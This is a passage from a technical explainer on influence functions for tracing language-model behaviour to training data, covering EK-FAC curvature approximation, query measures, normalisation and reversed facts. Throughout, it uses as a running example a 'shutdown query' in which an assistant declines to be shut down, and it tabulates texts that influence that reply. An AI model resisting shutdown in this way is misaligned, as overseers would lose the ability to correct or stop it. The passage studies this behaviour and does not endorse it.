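Damping also changes what the score measures. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. The linearisation error rose sharply when they removed more examples at once. Grosse and colleagues expect the PBRF to miss large reorganisations of a network, such as the formation of a complex circuit, because it describes only small moves around the final parameters. They check their scores against the PBRF but leave open how well the PBRF describes what happens in training.

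### Why cross-entropy makes the curvature easier to compute

Language models convert logits into probabilities with the softmax, the same formula the three-token model used. The softmax and cross-entropy together form a matching loss, a pairing for which $G$ equals the Fisher matrix. To estimate the Fisher matrix, we draw a next token from the model's own probabilities, compute the gradient of its log probability, multiply that gradient by its transpose, and average over many draws. This requires only first derivatives, which any training code can compute.

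In the three-token model, the first entries of the gradients for a, b and c are −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Weighting their squares by the model's probabilities gives $0.5\times0.25+0.3\times0.25+0.2\times0.25=0.25$, which is the top-left entry of the Hessian in the previous section. The other entries match too. Here $G$ also equals $H$, because the parameters are the logits, so the second derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters are zero.

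The equality between $G$ and the Fisher matrix depends on drawing the labels from the model. If training had stopped when every token had a probability of 1/3, the top-left entry of $G$ would be 0.222, but averaging over the labels in the training text, half of which are a, would give 0.278. Grosse and colleagues therefore give the network the real text as input but draw the labels from its output probabilities, so the labels no longer agree with the text that follows them. They acknowledge that this looks odd, but it is the correct way to estimate $G$.

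The sequence's loss must also be the sum of its token losses. If it is instead the mean over $T$ tokens, the curvature shrinks by a factor of $T$, but the gradient multiplied by itself shrinks by a factor of $T^2$. For the 512-token sequences of Grosse and colleagues, the two matrices would differ by a factor of 512.

None of these conditions applies to the query measure, which enters the score only through its gradient. It need not be convex, match a softmax or add up over tokens. The next section discusses the separate choice between summing and averaging over the query's tokens.

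### EK-FAC

Although $G$ uses only first derivatives, it is far too large to store. Grosse and colleagues approximate it with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), a method from optimisation research that relies on a neural network's layer structure.

The first simplification is to ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer's block of $G$ can be inverted separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries. But the gradient of the weights at one token position is the outer product of a vector of 1,000 incoming activations and a vector of 4,000 gradients from the layers above. The simpler method, K-FAC, assumes that these vectors are statistically independent. It then needs only the average outer product of the activation vector with itself, a matrix $A$ with 1 million entries, and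 the corresponding matrix $B$ for the gradients, with 16 million.

The inverses of $A$ and $B$ together give the inverse of the whole block. Pairing each eigenvector of $A$ with each eigenvector of $B$ gives 4 million directions in the layer's weight space. K-FAC estimates the curvature in each direction by multiplying the two corresponding eigenvalues, which is accurate only if activations and gradients are independent. For example, if a layer has a single weight, and its activation and gradient are both 2 on half of the tokens and both 0 on the rest, the true curvature is the average of $2^2\times2^2$ and 0, or 8. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared activation, 2, by the average squared gradient, also 2, and gets 4.

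EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the mean square of the gradient in that direction. This corrects the one-weight example exactly. In a larger layer, any errors in K-FAC's directions remain. EK-FAC also makes damping easy, since adding $\lambda I$ to the block adds $\lambda$ to each measured value. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ for each layer to a tenth of the layer's average measured value.

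The search for influential texts then has three steps:

1. Fit $A$, $B$ and the corrected curvatures on a sample of training text, once per model.
2. For each query, compute the gradient of the query measure, rotate it into the EK-FAC directions, divide each entry by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotate it back.
3. Compute the gradient of each candidate training sequence and take its dot product with every vector from step 2.

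Grosse and colleagues compress the vectors from step 2 to matrices of rank 32, which they found adds negligible error. Their scores cover only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, because they reduce computation by treating most of the rest of the network as fixed, including the attention layers that carry information between tokens. The fit also takes a lot of memory, since the eigenvectors and curvatures for the layer described above take up 5.25 times as much space as its weights.

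### How accurate the approximations are

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the PBRF, which they computed by minimising its objective directly. On small regression and image networks, they correlated the scores of 500 random training points with the PBRF and averaged the correlations over 10 test examples. They repeated this on a language model with 810 million parameters and five queries, including the shutdown exchange, approximating the PBRF with many optimisation steps. In every case EK-FAC matched the PBRF more closely than the plain dot product of gradients did, and about as well as LiSSA, the slower iterative solver that Koh and Liang had used. The test covers errors of linearisation and curvature, but by design it excludes the three gaps between the PBRF and retraining.

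Bao and colleagues compared several methods with a third reference, an accurate iterative solution of the same equation, on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters. For ten queries with 500 candidates each, the rank correlation with this reference was 0.61 for EK-FAC, 0.52 for LiSSA and 0.22 for the dot product. The reference method took 914 seconds per query. EK-FAC took under 4 seconds per query after an initial 1.2-hour fit, so it takes less total time from the fifth query on.

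Retraining experiments usually report a linear datamodelling score. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often halves, and train networks on each. To predict the query measure for a subset, they add up the influence scores of its members. The datamodelling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, averaged over random seeds. It therefore tests how well the influence scores predict the effect of removing half the data, and a good result does not guarantee that the highest-ranked text matters on its own.

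*Better Hessians Matter* applies this test to small networks that classify 1,617 images of handwritten digits. For each setting, Hong and colleagues trained about 5,000 networks, using 100 different halves of the data and 50 seeds for each half. They then replaced the full Hessian step by step with cruder matrices. The more accurate the curvature, the better the scores predicted the results of retraining. The full Hessian did at least as well as $G$, followed by $G$ without interactions between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total drop in the scores' accuracy for networks with eight layers.

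| Simplification | Share of curvature error, 10 epochs | Share of lost predictive accuracy, 10 epochs | Share of curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Share of lost predictive accuracy, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to $G$ | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Ignoring interactions between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Approximating each layer with EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| Dropping the eigenvalue correction | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

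After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), replacing $H$ with $G$ contributed little to the error in the curvature but caused most of the loss of accuracy in the predictions. This result is awkward for the PBRF, which was meant to handle networks that stopped training early. Using $G$ makes the score well defined and exact for the PBRF, but in these networks it also discarded information about what retraining would do. After 1,000 epochs, the substitution made little difference. These networks are tiny, and Hong and colleagues used no damping, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

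*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* improves on EK-FAC without changing the target. Its method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it with a few hundred iterations of a solver that uses $G$ itself. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 subsets, each half of the data, and 100 queries per setting. One setting was GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, which alone required 1,000 fine-tuning runs. ASTRA's datamodelling score was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging influence scores across networks trained with different seeds often raised it to 0.6. For an image network with convolution layers, where EK-FAC has to make extra assumptions, ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

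The scores therefore predict retraining imperfectly, but better than the table from Bae and colleagues would suggest. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in tests. Removing half of the data has a large effect, and averaging over seeds reduces noise, whereas Bae and colleagues measured the effect of one random example at a time.

It is less clear how much a more accurate approximation of curvature matters for language models. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve attribution in their GPT-2-type models, and they used K-FAC. They compressed the gradients before fitting the curvature, which *Better Hessians Matter* did not do, so the two results do not directly conflict.

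### Storing training gradients for later queries

EK-FAC leaves little to compute for each query except the training gradients. Storing these gradients would avoid recomputing them for later queries, but they are very large. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts one gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 gigabytes. At that size, the gradients for ten million sequences would take up 160 petabytes.

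Heo and colleagues first whiten each gradient, using $G+\lambda I$ in place of the Hessian. They keep its components along the EK-FAC directions of highest curvature, then use principal component analysis to find the combinations of these components that vary most across the training data. They store only the sign of each combination, along with one scale per layer module. Query gradients go through the same transformation but keep full precision.

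On GPT-2, the method predicted retraining better with 96 kilobytes per example than any competing compression method Heo and colleagues tested at 1,536 kilobytes. The uncompressed gradient is 162 megabytes. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the method reduced each gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes, small enough for the gradients of ten million sequences to fit on a single large disk. Retraining required too much computation at that scale, so they measured agreement with the uncompressed EK-FAC rankings instead. On GPT-2, methods that agreed better with EK-FAC had generally also predicted retraining better.

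Wang and colleagues found low-curvature directions essential, but how much is lost by discarding the flattest ones depends on the damping $\lambda$. After whitening, a direction with curvature $\kappa$ contributes roughly in proportion to $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$, which is close to 1 when $\kappa$ is well above $\lambda$ and close to 0 when it is well below. Directions in between can still matter, and for the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement with EK-FAC was still improving at the largest storage budget tested.

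Another option is to store gradients in a smaller but exact form. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a software library that can store each token's activations and incoming gradients instead of multiplying them out into the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a sequence of 512 tokens, this takes a quarter of the space. Above 2,048 tokens, the full gradient is smaller. The library can also record gradients during an ordinary training run and reuse them for later queries, but only if they were computed at the parameters the attribution method needs. The PBRF needs every gradient at the final parameters, and the parameters change throughout a run.

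### Pretraining text and a fine-tuned model

The same repair applies to the two-stage score of Bao and colleagues, in which the query is measured on a fine-tuned model and the training sequence comes from pretraining. Each Hessian becomes a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian:

$$\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top(G_{\text{ft}}+\lambda_{\text{ft}}I)^{-1}(G_{\text{pt}}+\lambda_{\text{pt}}I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta_{\text{pt}}).$$

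The penalty $\alpha$, which ties the fine-tuned parameters to the pretrained ones, is now part of $\lambda_{\text{ft}}$. For a single parameter, if the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, a shift in the pretrained value moves the fine-tuned value by a fraction $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$ of the shift. Bao and colleagues use values of $\alpha$ up to $10^{-4}$. At that value, a direction with curvature 0.25 retains only 0.04% of the shift, while a direction with curvature $10^{-4}$ retains half. Pretraining text therefore affects the query mostly through directions in which the fine-tuning loss has little curvature.

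Fine-tuning usually includes no such penalty, and Bao and colleagues add it afterwards as an assumption. To check it, they compared two fine-tuned models with their pretrained originals and found that fine-tuning had moved the weights by at most 8% of their length. The penalty would have added 0.018 and 0.005 to final fine-tuning losses of 1.61 and 0.82. These figures show that the models stayed close to their starting points, but not that the fine-tuned parameters would follow a shift in the pretrained ones by the fraction the formula implies.

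There is some evidence that the second stage helps. On a benchmark of facts with known source sentences, the two-stage score found the sources more often than the single-stage score when damping was $10^{-6}$ or less. At $10^{-4}$, both scores performed about as well as a plain dot product. Even the best results were far from perfect.

### Derivatives through the training run

The PBRF is one replacement for leave-one-out retraining. Another is unrolled differentiation, which measures how the end point of the actual training run would change if a text had been weighted slightly more during training. It doesn't require the network to have reached a minimum, because it differentiates through the training steps themselves.

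With one parameter, constant curvature $h$ and step size $\eta$, each step of gradient descent moves the parameter by $-\eta$ times the slope. Extra weight $\epsilon$ on a text with slope $g$ adds a push of $-\eta\epsilon g$ at every step, while the rest of the data shrinks all earlier displacement by a factor of $1-\eta h$. After $T$ steps from the minimum, the total shift is

$$-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{h}\left(1-(1-\eta h)^T\right).$$

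As $T$ grows, this approaches the influence function's value, provided that $\eta h$ is between 0 and 2. In the two-parameter example of the previous section, the sequences X and Y had scores of 0.5 and 2. With a step size of 0.1 and only 10 steps, the scores would be 0.50 and 0.45, because the parameter with low curvature has had little time to move. Stopping after $T$ steps is roughly equivalent to damping with $\lambda = 1/(\eta T)$, which is 1 here, and with $\lambda=1$ both scores were 0.4. This suggests interpreting damping in the PBRF as a limit on how long the network can respond.

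A text that appears only once also matters less the earlier it appears. Ten steps after the text appears, 0.6% of the change it made to the parameters remains in the direction with curvature 4, and 78% remains in the direction with curvature 0.25. The influence function does not account for the order of the data because it depends only on the final parameters.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative through the whole training run, using the actual gradients and curvature at each step in place of the constants above. SOURCE, an earlier approximation, divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as stationary within each. Sindlinger and colleagues left both out of their comparison because both methods scale poorly to many queries. The result is still a derivative, so it may not predict the effects of removing a large body of text.

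### One run or the average of many

A derivative through one training run applies to that run's seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. *Better Hessians Matter* reports that Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute much of the apparent error of influence functions in leave-one-out tests to differences between seeds. They propose studying how training data affects the whole distribution of models that different seeds produce.

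Suppose the loss on a query varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, and removing one training sequence changes the average loss by 0.0001 nats. Measuring that change with a standard error half its size would require 80,000 training runs with the sequence and another 80,000 without it. Removing a large group of sequences makes the effect easier to detect, which is one reason retraining experiments rarely remove just one.

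The appropriate target depends on the purpose. Someone investigating why a particular model gave the shutdown reply needs an answer for that model, including any effects specific to its seed. A developer deciding whether to remove some text before the next pretraining run needs the average effect across seeds, since the next run will have a different seed. The averaged scores of Wang and colleagues suit the second purpose, but for a large language model they would require several pretraining runs. Grosse and colleagues computed each score from a single trained model.

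## Which tokens of the query should count, and does length matter?

In the influence formula, the Hessian comes from the training loss and is the same for every query. The query enters only through the gradient of its measure, so the tokens included in that measure help decide which training texts rank highest. For a completion $y_1,\dots,y_m$, Grosse and colleagues use the completion log-likelihood:

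$$f(\theta)=\log p(\text{completion}\mid\text{prompt};\theta)=\sum_{s=1}^{m}\log p(y_s\mid\text{prompt},y_1,\dots,y_{s-1};\theta).$$

The model reads the prompt, but the sum has no term for predicting it. This is called masking the prompt.

### What masking the prompt leaves out

Scoring the prompt as well would add $\log p(\text{prompt})$ to the measure. Because influence is linear in the measure, each training text's score would become the sum of its scores on the prompt and the completion. For the shutdown query, a text could then rank highly by making the person's words more predictable, even if it had no effect on the reply.

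A long prompt can outweigh the completion when the loss covers the whole sequence. In the three-token model, let the prompt be "a a a a" and the completion "c". If only the completion counts, an extra "c" in the training data scores 4 and an extra "a" scores −1. If the whole sequence counts, the extra "c" scores −4 + 4 = 0 and the extra "a" scores 4 − 1 = 3. The whole-sequence measure therefore ranks the extra "a" first, although it makes the completion less likely.

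The prompt still affects the gradient when its tokens are masked, because the gradient depends on the network's activations at each completion token, and those activations depend on the prompt. This is mostly desirable, since the probability of the reply depends on what the person said. But the layout of a dialogue and the format of an answer also affect the gradient.

The format of an answer can matter more than its subject. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote five question-answering benchmarks in seven formats, including True/False, a choice of letters, and JSON (a structured data format). They computed gradients on the answer tokens only and measured the cosine similarity between datasets, correcting for noise within each one. Similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format, but about zero between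 versions of the same benchmark in different classes of format, such as True/False and JSON. The pattern held in eight models from four families. However, the comparison used no inverse Hessian, which would have weakened directions that many texts share. An answer of one letter also leaves little room for content, so the effect may be smaller for a long reply like the one in the shutdown query.

Correcting for curvature does not completely solve the problem. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used thousands of factual queries built from templates and found that many top-ranked texts mostly imitated the template. They therefore estimated part of the curvature matrix from the queries' own gradients, which weakened the directions the queries had in common (roughly the strongest 1,000 of 65,536). This requires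 many queries with the same template, so it does not help with a single exchange.

### Whole sequences, completions and single answers

Scoring the whole sequence makes sense when there is no prompt. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies grammar using the log probability of entire sentences, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". Only "themselves" shows whether the model has learned the rule, but every other word contributes to the score. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a training text may score highly because it resembles the query in some way unrelated to the rule. A later section discusses how both papers compare each sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

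Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, score the whole completion. For example, when asked to calculate (7 − 4) * 7 step by step, the model worked out 7 − 4 = 3, then 3 * 7 = 21, and concluded that the answer was 21. A training text can therefore rank highly for supporting the explanation, the arithmetic or the conclusion.

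Scoring only the final "21" would measure a different skill from the one the model used to find the answer. If the working stays in the context, the model has just written "3 * 7 = 21", so the measure would mostly reflect its ability to copy. Removing the working would make the measure reflect its ability to answer in one step.

A single-answer query works best when the prompt leaves only the answer to fill in. For the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:", Chang and colleagues score only "USA". By contrast, when Ruis and colleagues asked for the tallest mountain and its height, the model's completion included a restatement of the question, Mount Everest's name and location in the Himalayas, and a height. The score on that completion combines influence on several facts with influence on the phrasing.

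### Sum, mean or per nat

Dividing $f$ by the number of tokens divides its gradient, and therefore every training text's score, by the same number, so the ranking for a single query does not change. Replacing $f$ with any smooth, strictly increasing function of $f$, including the probability itself, also preserves the ranking, because the chain rule multiplies every score by the same positive factor.

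Dividing by the completion's loss in nats also leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as the divisor is computed at the current parameters and held constant. If the divisor varied with the parameters, the measure would be $\log p$ divided by $-\log p$, which is always −1, so its gradient would be zero.

The choice matters when we average scores over several queries. Suppose one query in the three-token model is "a a a a a a", with a loss of 4.16 nats, and another is "c", with a loss of 1.61 nats. The table gives each training token's average score over the two queries.

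| Training token | Sum over tokens | Mean per token | Per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.5 | 0 | 0.41 |
| b | −3.5 | −1 | −1.03 |
| c | −1 | 1.5 | 0.52 |

With sums, the longer query dominates and *a* ranks first. With either kind of division, *c* ranks first. Sums are appropriate if a nat of improvement matters equally wherever it occurs, and means are appropriate if each query should count equally regardless of length. For a similar reason, Dai and colleagues average within each type of test sentence before averaging across types, so that a type with more examples does not count for more.

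The divisor also matters when comparing the sizes of scores between queries. Grosse and colleagues report scores on a scale where 1 means that one extra copy of the text raises the completion's log probability by 1 nat. A score of 0.1 is 1% of the total if the completion's loss is 10 nats, but 0.1% if its loss is 100 nats.

Ruis and colleagues compared how strongly individual documents influence factual answers and reasoning. To put completions of different lengths on a common scale, they divided each score by the completion's information content, $-\log p(\text{completion}\mid\text{prompt})$, which gives the change in log probability per nat of information.

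A per-nat score also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose two completions both have 20 tokens, but one has a loss of 2 nats and the other 40. The same raw score of 0.1 becomes 0.05 for the first and 0.0025 for the second. A difference in per-nat scores between two groups of queries could therefore come from the training texts' effects or from the losses used as divisors, so both are worth reporting.

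### Normalising the training gradients

Dividing by a property of the training text can change the ranking even for a single query, because each text has a different divisor.

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) introduced this kind of normalisation because plain influence scores ranked the same few outliers and mislabelled examples highly for many different queries. These examples have high losses and large gradients, so they affect predictions everywhere. *RelatIF* instead ranks examples by how much reweighting each one could change the query's loss if it could change the model by only a fixed amount.

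They measure the change in the model by the expected squared change in loss on outputs drawn from the model itself. Write $I(q,m)$ for the influence score of training text $m$ on query $q$, and $I(m,m)$ for the text's self-influence. Giving the text extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the model by about $\epsilon^2 I(m,m)$, so a limit of $\delta^2$ allows a weight of $\delta/\sqrt{I(m,m)}$. The effect on the query is then $\delta$ times

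$$\frac{I(q,m)}{\sqrt{I(m,m)}}.$$

This is $\ell$-relative influence. A second version limits how far the parameters move, and divides by $\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m)\rVert$ instead.

For example, if a query in the three-token model has seven a's and three c's, an extra a scores 7 − 3 = 4 and an extra c scores −7 + 12 = 5. Their self-influences are 1 and 4, so their $\ell$-relative influences are 4 and 2.5. The extra a therefore helps the query more relative to how much it disturbs the model, even though the extra c helps more in total.

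Barshan and colleagues collected the five most influential training examples for each of 10,000 test images given to an image classifier. Plain influence returned 4,869 distinct examples, to which the model gave an average probability of 0.511. Relative influence returned about 26,430, with an average probability of 0.928. The examples from relative influence are more typical and more specific to the query, but less useful for finding errors in the data, because a mislabelled example that distorts many predictions ranks lower.

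The denominator also takes extra computation with an iterative solver such as LiSSA, which would need an inverse-Hessian product for every candidate text, whereas the plain score needs one per query. Methods that whiten and store every training gradient need almost no extra computation, because the denominator is the length of the stored vector.

Text length is another reason to normalise. If a text's $T$ token gradients were independent and similar in size, the norm of their sum would grow as $\sqrt{T}$ and the norm of their mean would shrink as $1/\sqrt{T}$. A 400-token text would then have four times the gradient norm of a 25-token text under a summed loss, and a quarter under a mean loss. Tokens in real text are not independent, but both biases occur in practice.

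Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, encountered the bias towards short texts. LESS selects fine-tuning examples that resemble a few examples of a target task, and it uses the mean loss over each completion. Longer completions had smaller gradients, so a plain dot product favoured short ones. LESS therefore uses

$$\sum_i \bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(\nabla L(z_q,\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z_m,\theta_i)\big),$$

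where $\theta_i$ are the parameters after pass $i$ through the data, $\bar\eta_i$ is the average step size in that pass, and $\Gamma$ is the update that the Adam optimiser would make for the training text. There is no inverse Hessian.

Xia and colleagues used each method to select 5% of about 270,000 examples, then fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on them. The benchmarks cover exam questions (MMLU), questions in several languages (TydiQA) and reasoning tasks (BBH). Randomly selected examples had an average length of 105.

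| Target benchmark | Result, random | Result, dot product | Result, cosine | Length, dot product | Length, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 11 | 15 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 20 | 44 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 19 | 101 |

Selecting with the dot product did worse than random selection on two of the three benchmarks. Kim and colleagues describe the cosine in LESS as a guard against favoring long answers, but Xia and colleagues found that the dot product favors short ones.

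Chang and colleagues sum over tokens, so their problem was long, irrelevant texts. Their method, TrackStar, transforms each gradient and then scales it to length 1:

$$g(z)=R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{g(z_q)}{\lVert g(z_q)\rVert}\cdot\frac{g(z_m)}{\lVert g(z_m)\rVert}.$$

Here $V$ is the optimiser's running estimate of each parameter's squared gradient, $P$ is a random projection to fewer dimensions, and $R$ is the curvature matrix discussed above. The query's length is the same for every training text, so only the training text's length affects the ranking. Chang and colleagues therefore treat unit normalisation as equivalent to $\ell$-relative influence.

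To test the scores, Chang and colleagues took one further training step on each of the ten top-ranked texts and measured the change in the correct answer's probability. In a version without $R$, the average rise was 0.04% without unit normalisation and 1.95% with it. The larger rise with normalisation is surprising, because a limit on the overall change should exclude some texts with large effects on the query. They conclude that normalisation removes noise.

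Unit normalisation has drawbacks too. A text that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a tiny gradient, but scaling that gradient to length 1 can give the text a high score. The cosine also does not fully correct for repetition. For one query that the model answered with "English", TrackStar's third-ranked text was a page repeating that an entry was available only in English and other languages.

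Raw scores are the right choice for predicting the effect of adding or removing a text, since only they estimate a change in nats. Normalised scores are better for finding texts specific to a query, particularly when candidates vary in length. Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues avoid the length problem by using training sequences of 512 tokens. Dai and colleagues combine EK-FAC with $\ell$-relative influence. In their retraining test, removing the selected sentences did more damage than removing random sentences of the same length.

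### Choosing the completion

The completion can be the model's own output, a reference answer or a text that the investigator wrote. When Chang and colleagues asked their model for the language of the word "Présent", it answered English, but the reference answer was French. Scoring "French" finds texts that support the right answer, so investigating the mistake requires scoring "English". Chang and colleagues mostly score reference answers, and score the model's own answers for the 1,592 queries where its answer was counted as wrong. Some of those answers were also correct, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, where the reference answer was "comedian".

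Ruis and colleagues score the output of a fine-tuned model. They chose their factual queries so that half of the model's answers were right. They compute the query gradient on the fine-tuned model, and the training gradients and curvature on the pretrained one. This amounts to replacing the fine-tuning stage's inverse Hessian with the identity matrix in the two-stage formula of the previous section.

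A completion can have an influence score even if no model produced it, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability and $\log p$ therefore has a gradient for any text. Grosse and colleagues scored the assistant's replies on pretrained models that were smaller than the model behind the assistant. They also wrote some queries themselves and translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish.

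But a well-defined score may have little bearing on the model's behaviour. If a completion has a loss of 100 nats, raising its log probability by 0.1 changes its probability from about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to 4.1 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A model's own reply of 100 tokens at 1 nat each is just as improbable, so a probability this small doesn't show that the completion is unusual. A better check is to compare its loss per token with that of the model's own replies. If a text averages 6 nats per token and the model's own replies average 1, the score concerns something the model would almost never write.

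Rare completions can also have very large scores. In a context-free model like the three-token one, a token with probability 0.001 would score 999 on itself, compared with 4 for c. Dividing each score by the token's loss in nats still leaves scores of about 145 and 2.5.

### Splitting a score across layers and tokens

EK-FAC treats layers as independent, so the score is a sum of separate contributions from each layer. Splitting each contribution by token position as well gives

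$$\text{score}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\nabla_\ell L(z_q)^\top(G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1}r_{\ell,t},$$

where $\ell$ runs over layers and $r_{\ell,t}$ is the part of the training text's gradient that arises in layer $\ell$ at position $t$.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about equally across layers when averaged over 50 queries to their largest model, but the pattern varied by query. Influence on simple facts and memorised quotations was mostly in the upper layers, and influence on mathematics and code was mostly in the middle ones. They also re-ranked 10,000 high-scoring texts for a query about how inflation is measured, using one group of layers at a time. The top texts for the lower and upper layers contained the answer, "consumer price index", while the top text for the middle layers discussed economic indicators without using that phrase.

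These shares depend on ignoring interactions between layers. Suppose two layers each have one parameter with curvature 1, and their interaction term is 0.5. If the query's gradient is (1, 0) and the training text's is (0, 1), the layer-by-layer score is zero, but the full matrix gives −0.67. That amount can't be correctly assigned to one layer.

A token's share can also differ from the effect of deleting the token. The shares add up to the text's score, but the deletion effects may not. If a text is influential only because it trains the model to predict "George" after "President", deleting either word removes all of that influence, so the two deletion effects add up to twice the score. Grosse and colleagues give another example, in which attention layers gather information at a punctuation mark. The mark could then have a large share even though deleting an earlier word would change the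 score more.

Grosse and colleagues also tried to directly estimate the effect of erasing a token. They set its term in the loss to zero to remove it as a prediction target, and set its embedding (the vector the network receives for it) to zero to remove it as an input, though they did not consider zeroing the embedding satisfactory. They mostly used the simpler shares to locate the relevant passage, and found the signs of individual tokens' shares hard to interpret.

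The shares also help identify suspicious results, because texts whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. To measure this concentration, Grosse and colleagues divide the square root of the sum of the squared shares by the sum of the shares' absolute values. The ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, and about 0.04 if 512 tokens have equal shares. They mark texts with a ratio above two-thirds as spurious, but leave open whether these texts' influence is real or an error in the method.

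## What training text do loss queries find, and does removing it change the model?

Grosse and colleagues used the completion log-likelihood to search for training text that influenced several dozen completions, on models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

### How widely influence is spread

Much of the influence comes from a small share of the text. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But no single sequence had much influence. For eight queries to the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1, the score at which an extra copy of the sequence would raise the completion's log probability by 1 nat. The completions contain far more than 1 nat of information, so Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned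 each one from many texts together.

The highest scores roughly follow a power law, with an exponent of 2.28 for the shutdown query. If this is the exponent of the density, as the paper's remarks about infinite variance imply, sequences with twice the score are about 2.4 times as rare, and searching ten times as many sequences should raise the top score about sixfold. The searches covered only part of the corpus, so the rest probably contains texts more influential than the scene with Hal.

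Low scores could also mean that the method misses memorised text. To test this, Grosse and colleagues used six famous passages as queries. The top-ranked sequences always contained the passage, but the scores varied greatly. The best match for part of the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, while the best match for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009. A low score is therefore not evidence against memorisation, because one more copy of a sentence the model has already memorised may change the model very little.

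### More abstract matches in larger models

The highest-ranked training texts for the smallest model often shared only a word or phrase with the query, while those for the largest model shared the query's subject or method.

| Query | Highly ranked text, 810 million parameters | Highly ranked text, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant declines to be shut down | A history of Anglican churches in the American colonies, which contains "existing" | A ship's computer asks its crew to stay |
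| An assistant rejects a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | A comment on parody, which contains "race to the bottom" | Advice on designing objectives for AI agents |
| A word problem about selling clips | A lawsuit over clips in an elevator accident | A worked example about average numbers of friends |
| A binary search with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search written in Java |

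Grosse and colleagues took some of these examples from slightly below the top of the list, so the table illustrates the pattern but does not measure it. They described the whole top 50 for one query, whose completion was a comic account of Justin Bieber's time as prime minister of Canada. For the smallest model, all 50 texts contained keywords from the completion, such as "Nickelback". For the largest, they were political satire, fake news and parodies. When the query was about a simple fact, though, even the smallest model's top texts often stated the fact.

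Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for two English queries and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of those queries. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size.

These comparisons depend on EK-FAC being about as accurate for large models as for small ones. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF on the 810-million-parameter model but not on the larger ones.

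### Facts in reverse order

For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential training texts consistently mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues tested this pattern with invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", computing the loss only on the name. Reworded versions of the sentence stayed highly influential as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made almost no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

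The same effect appeared in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one training text scored 0.116 when the English came before the Mandarin. Swapping the two languages reduced its score to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the network's layer structure is the cause. The lower layers represent the preceding words, and the upper layers predict the next one. Training on "George Washington was the first President" changes how the lower layers represent Washington and how the upper layers predict the office, and neither change helps the model predict Washington's name. They add that influence functions describe only small changes around the final parameters, so a full training run might still connect the two orders.

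Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, avoided that limitation by measuring influence directly. They fine-tuned Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on one sentence at a time, each about invented things, and recorded how its loss changed on other sentences. After training on a sentence of the form "A belongs to B", the model was no better at telling the true statement "B contains A" from the false "B belongs to A". It did better when the original sentence was in the prompt instead. So the weak influence of reversed facts is probably not just an artefact of the formula, although one fine-tuning step is much less training than a full training run.

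### Answers and procedures

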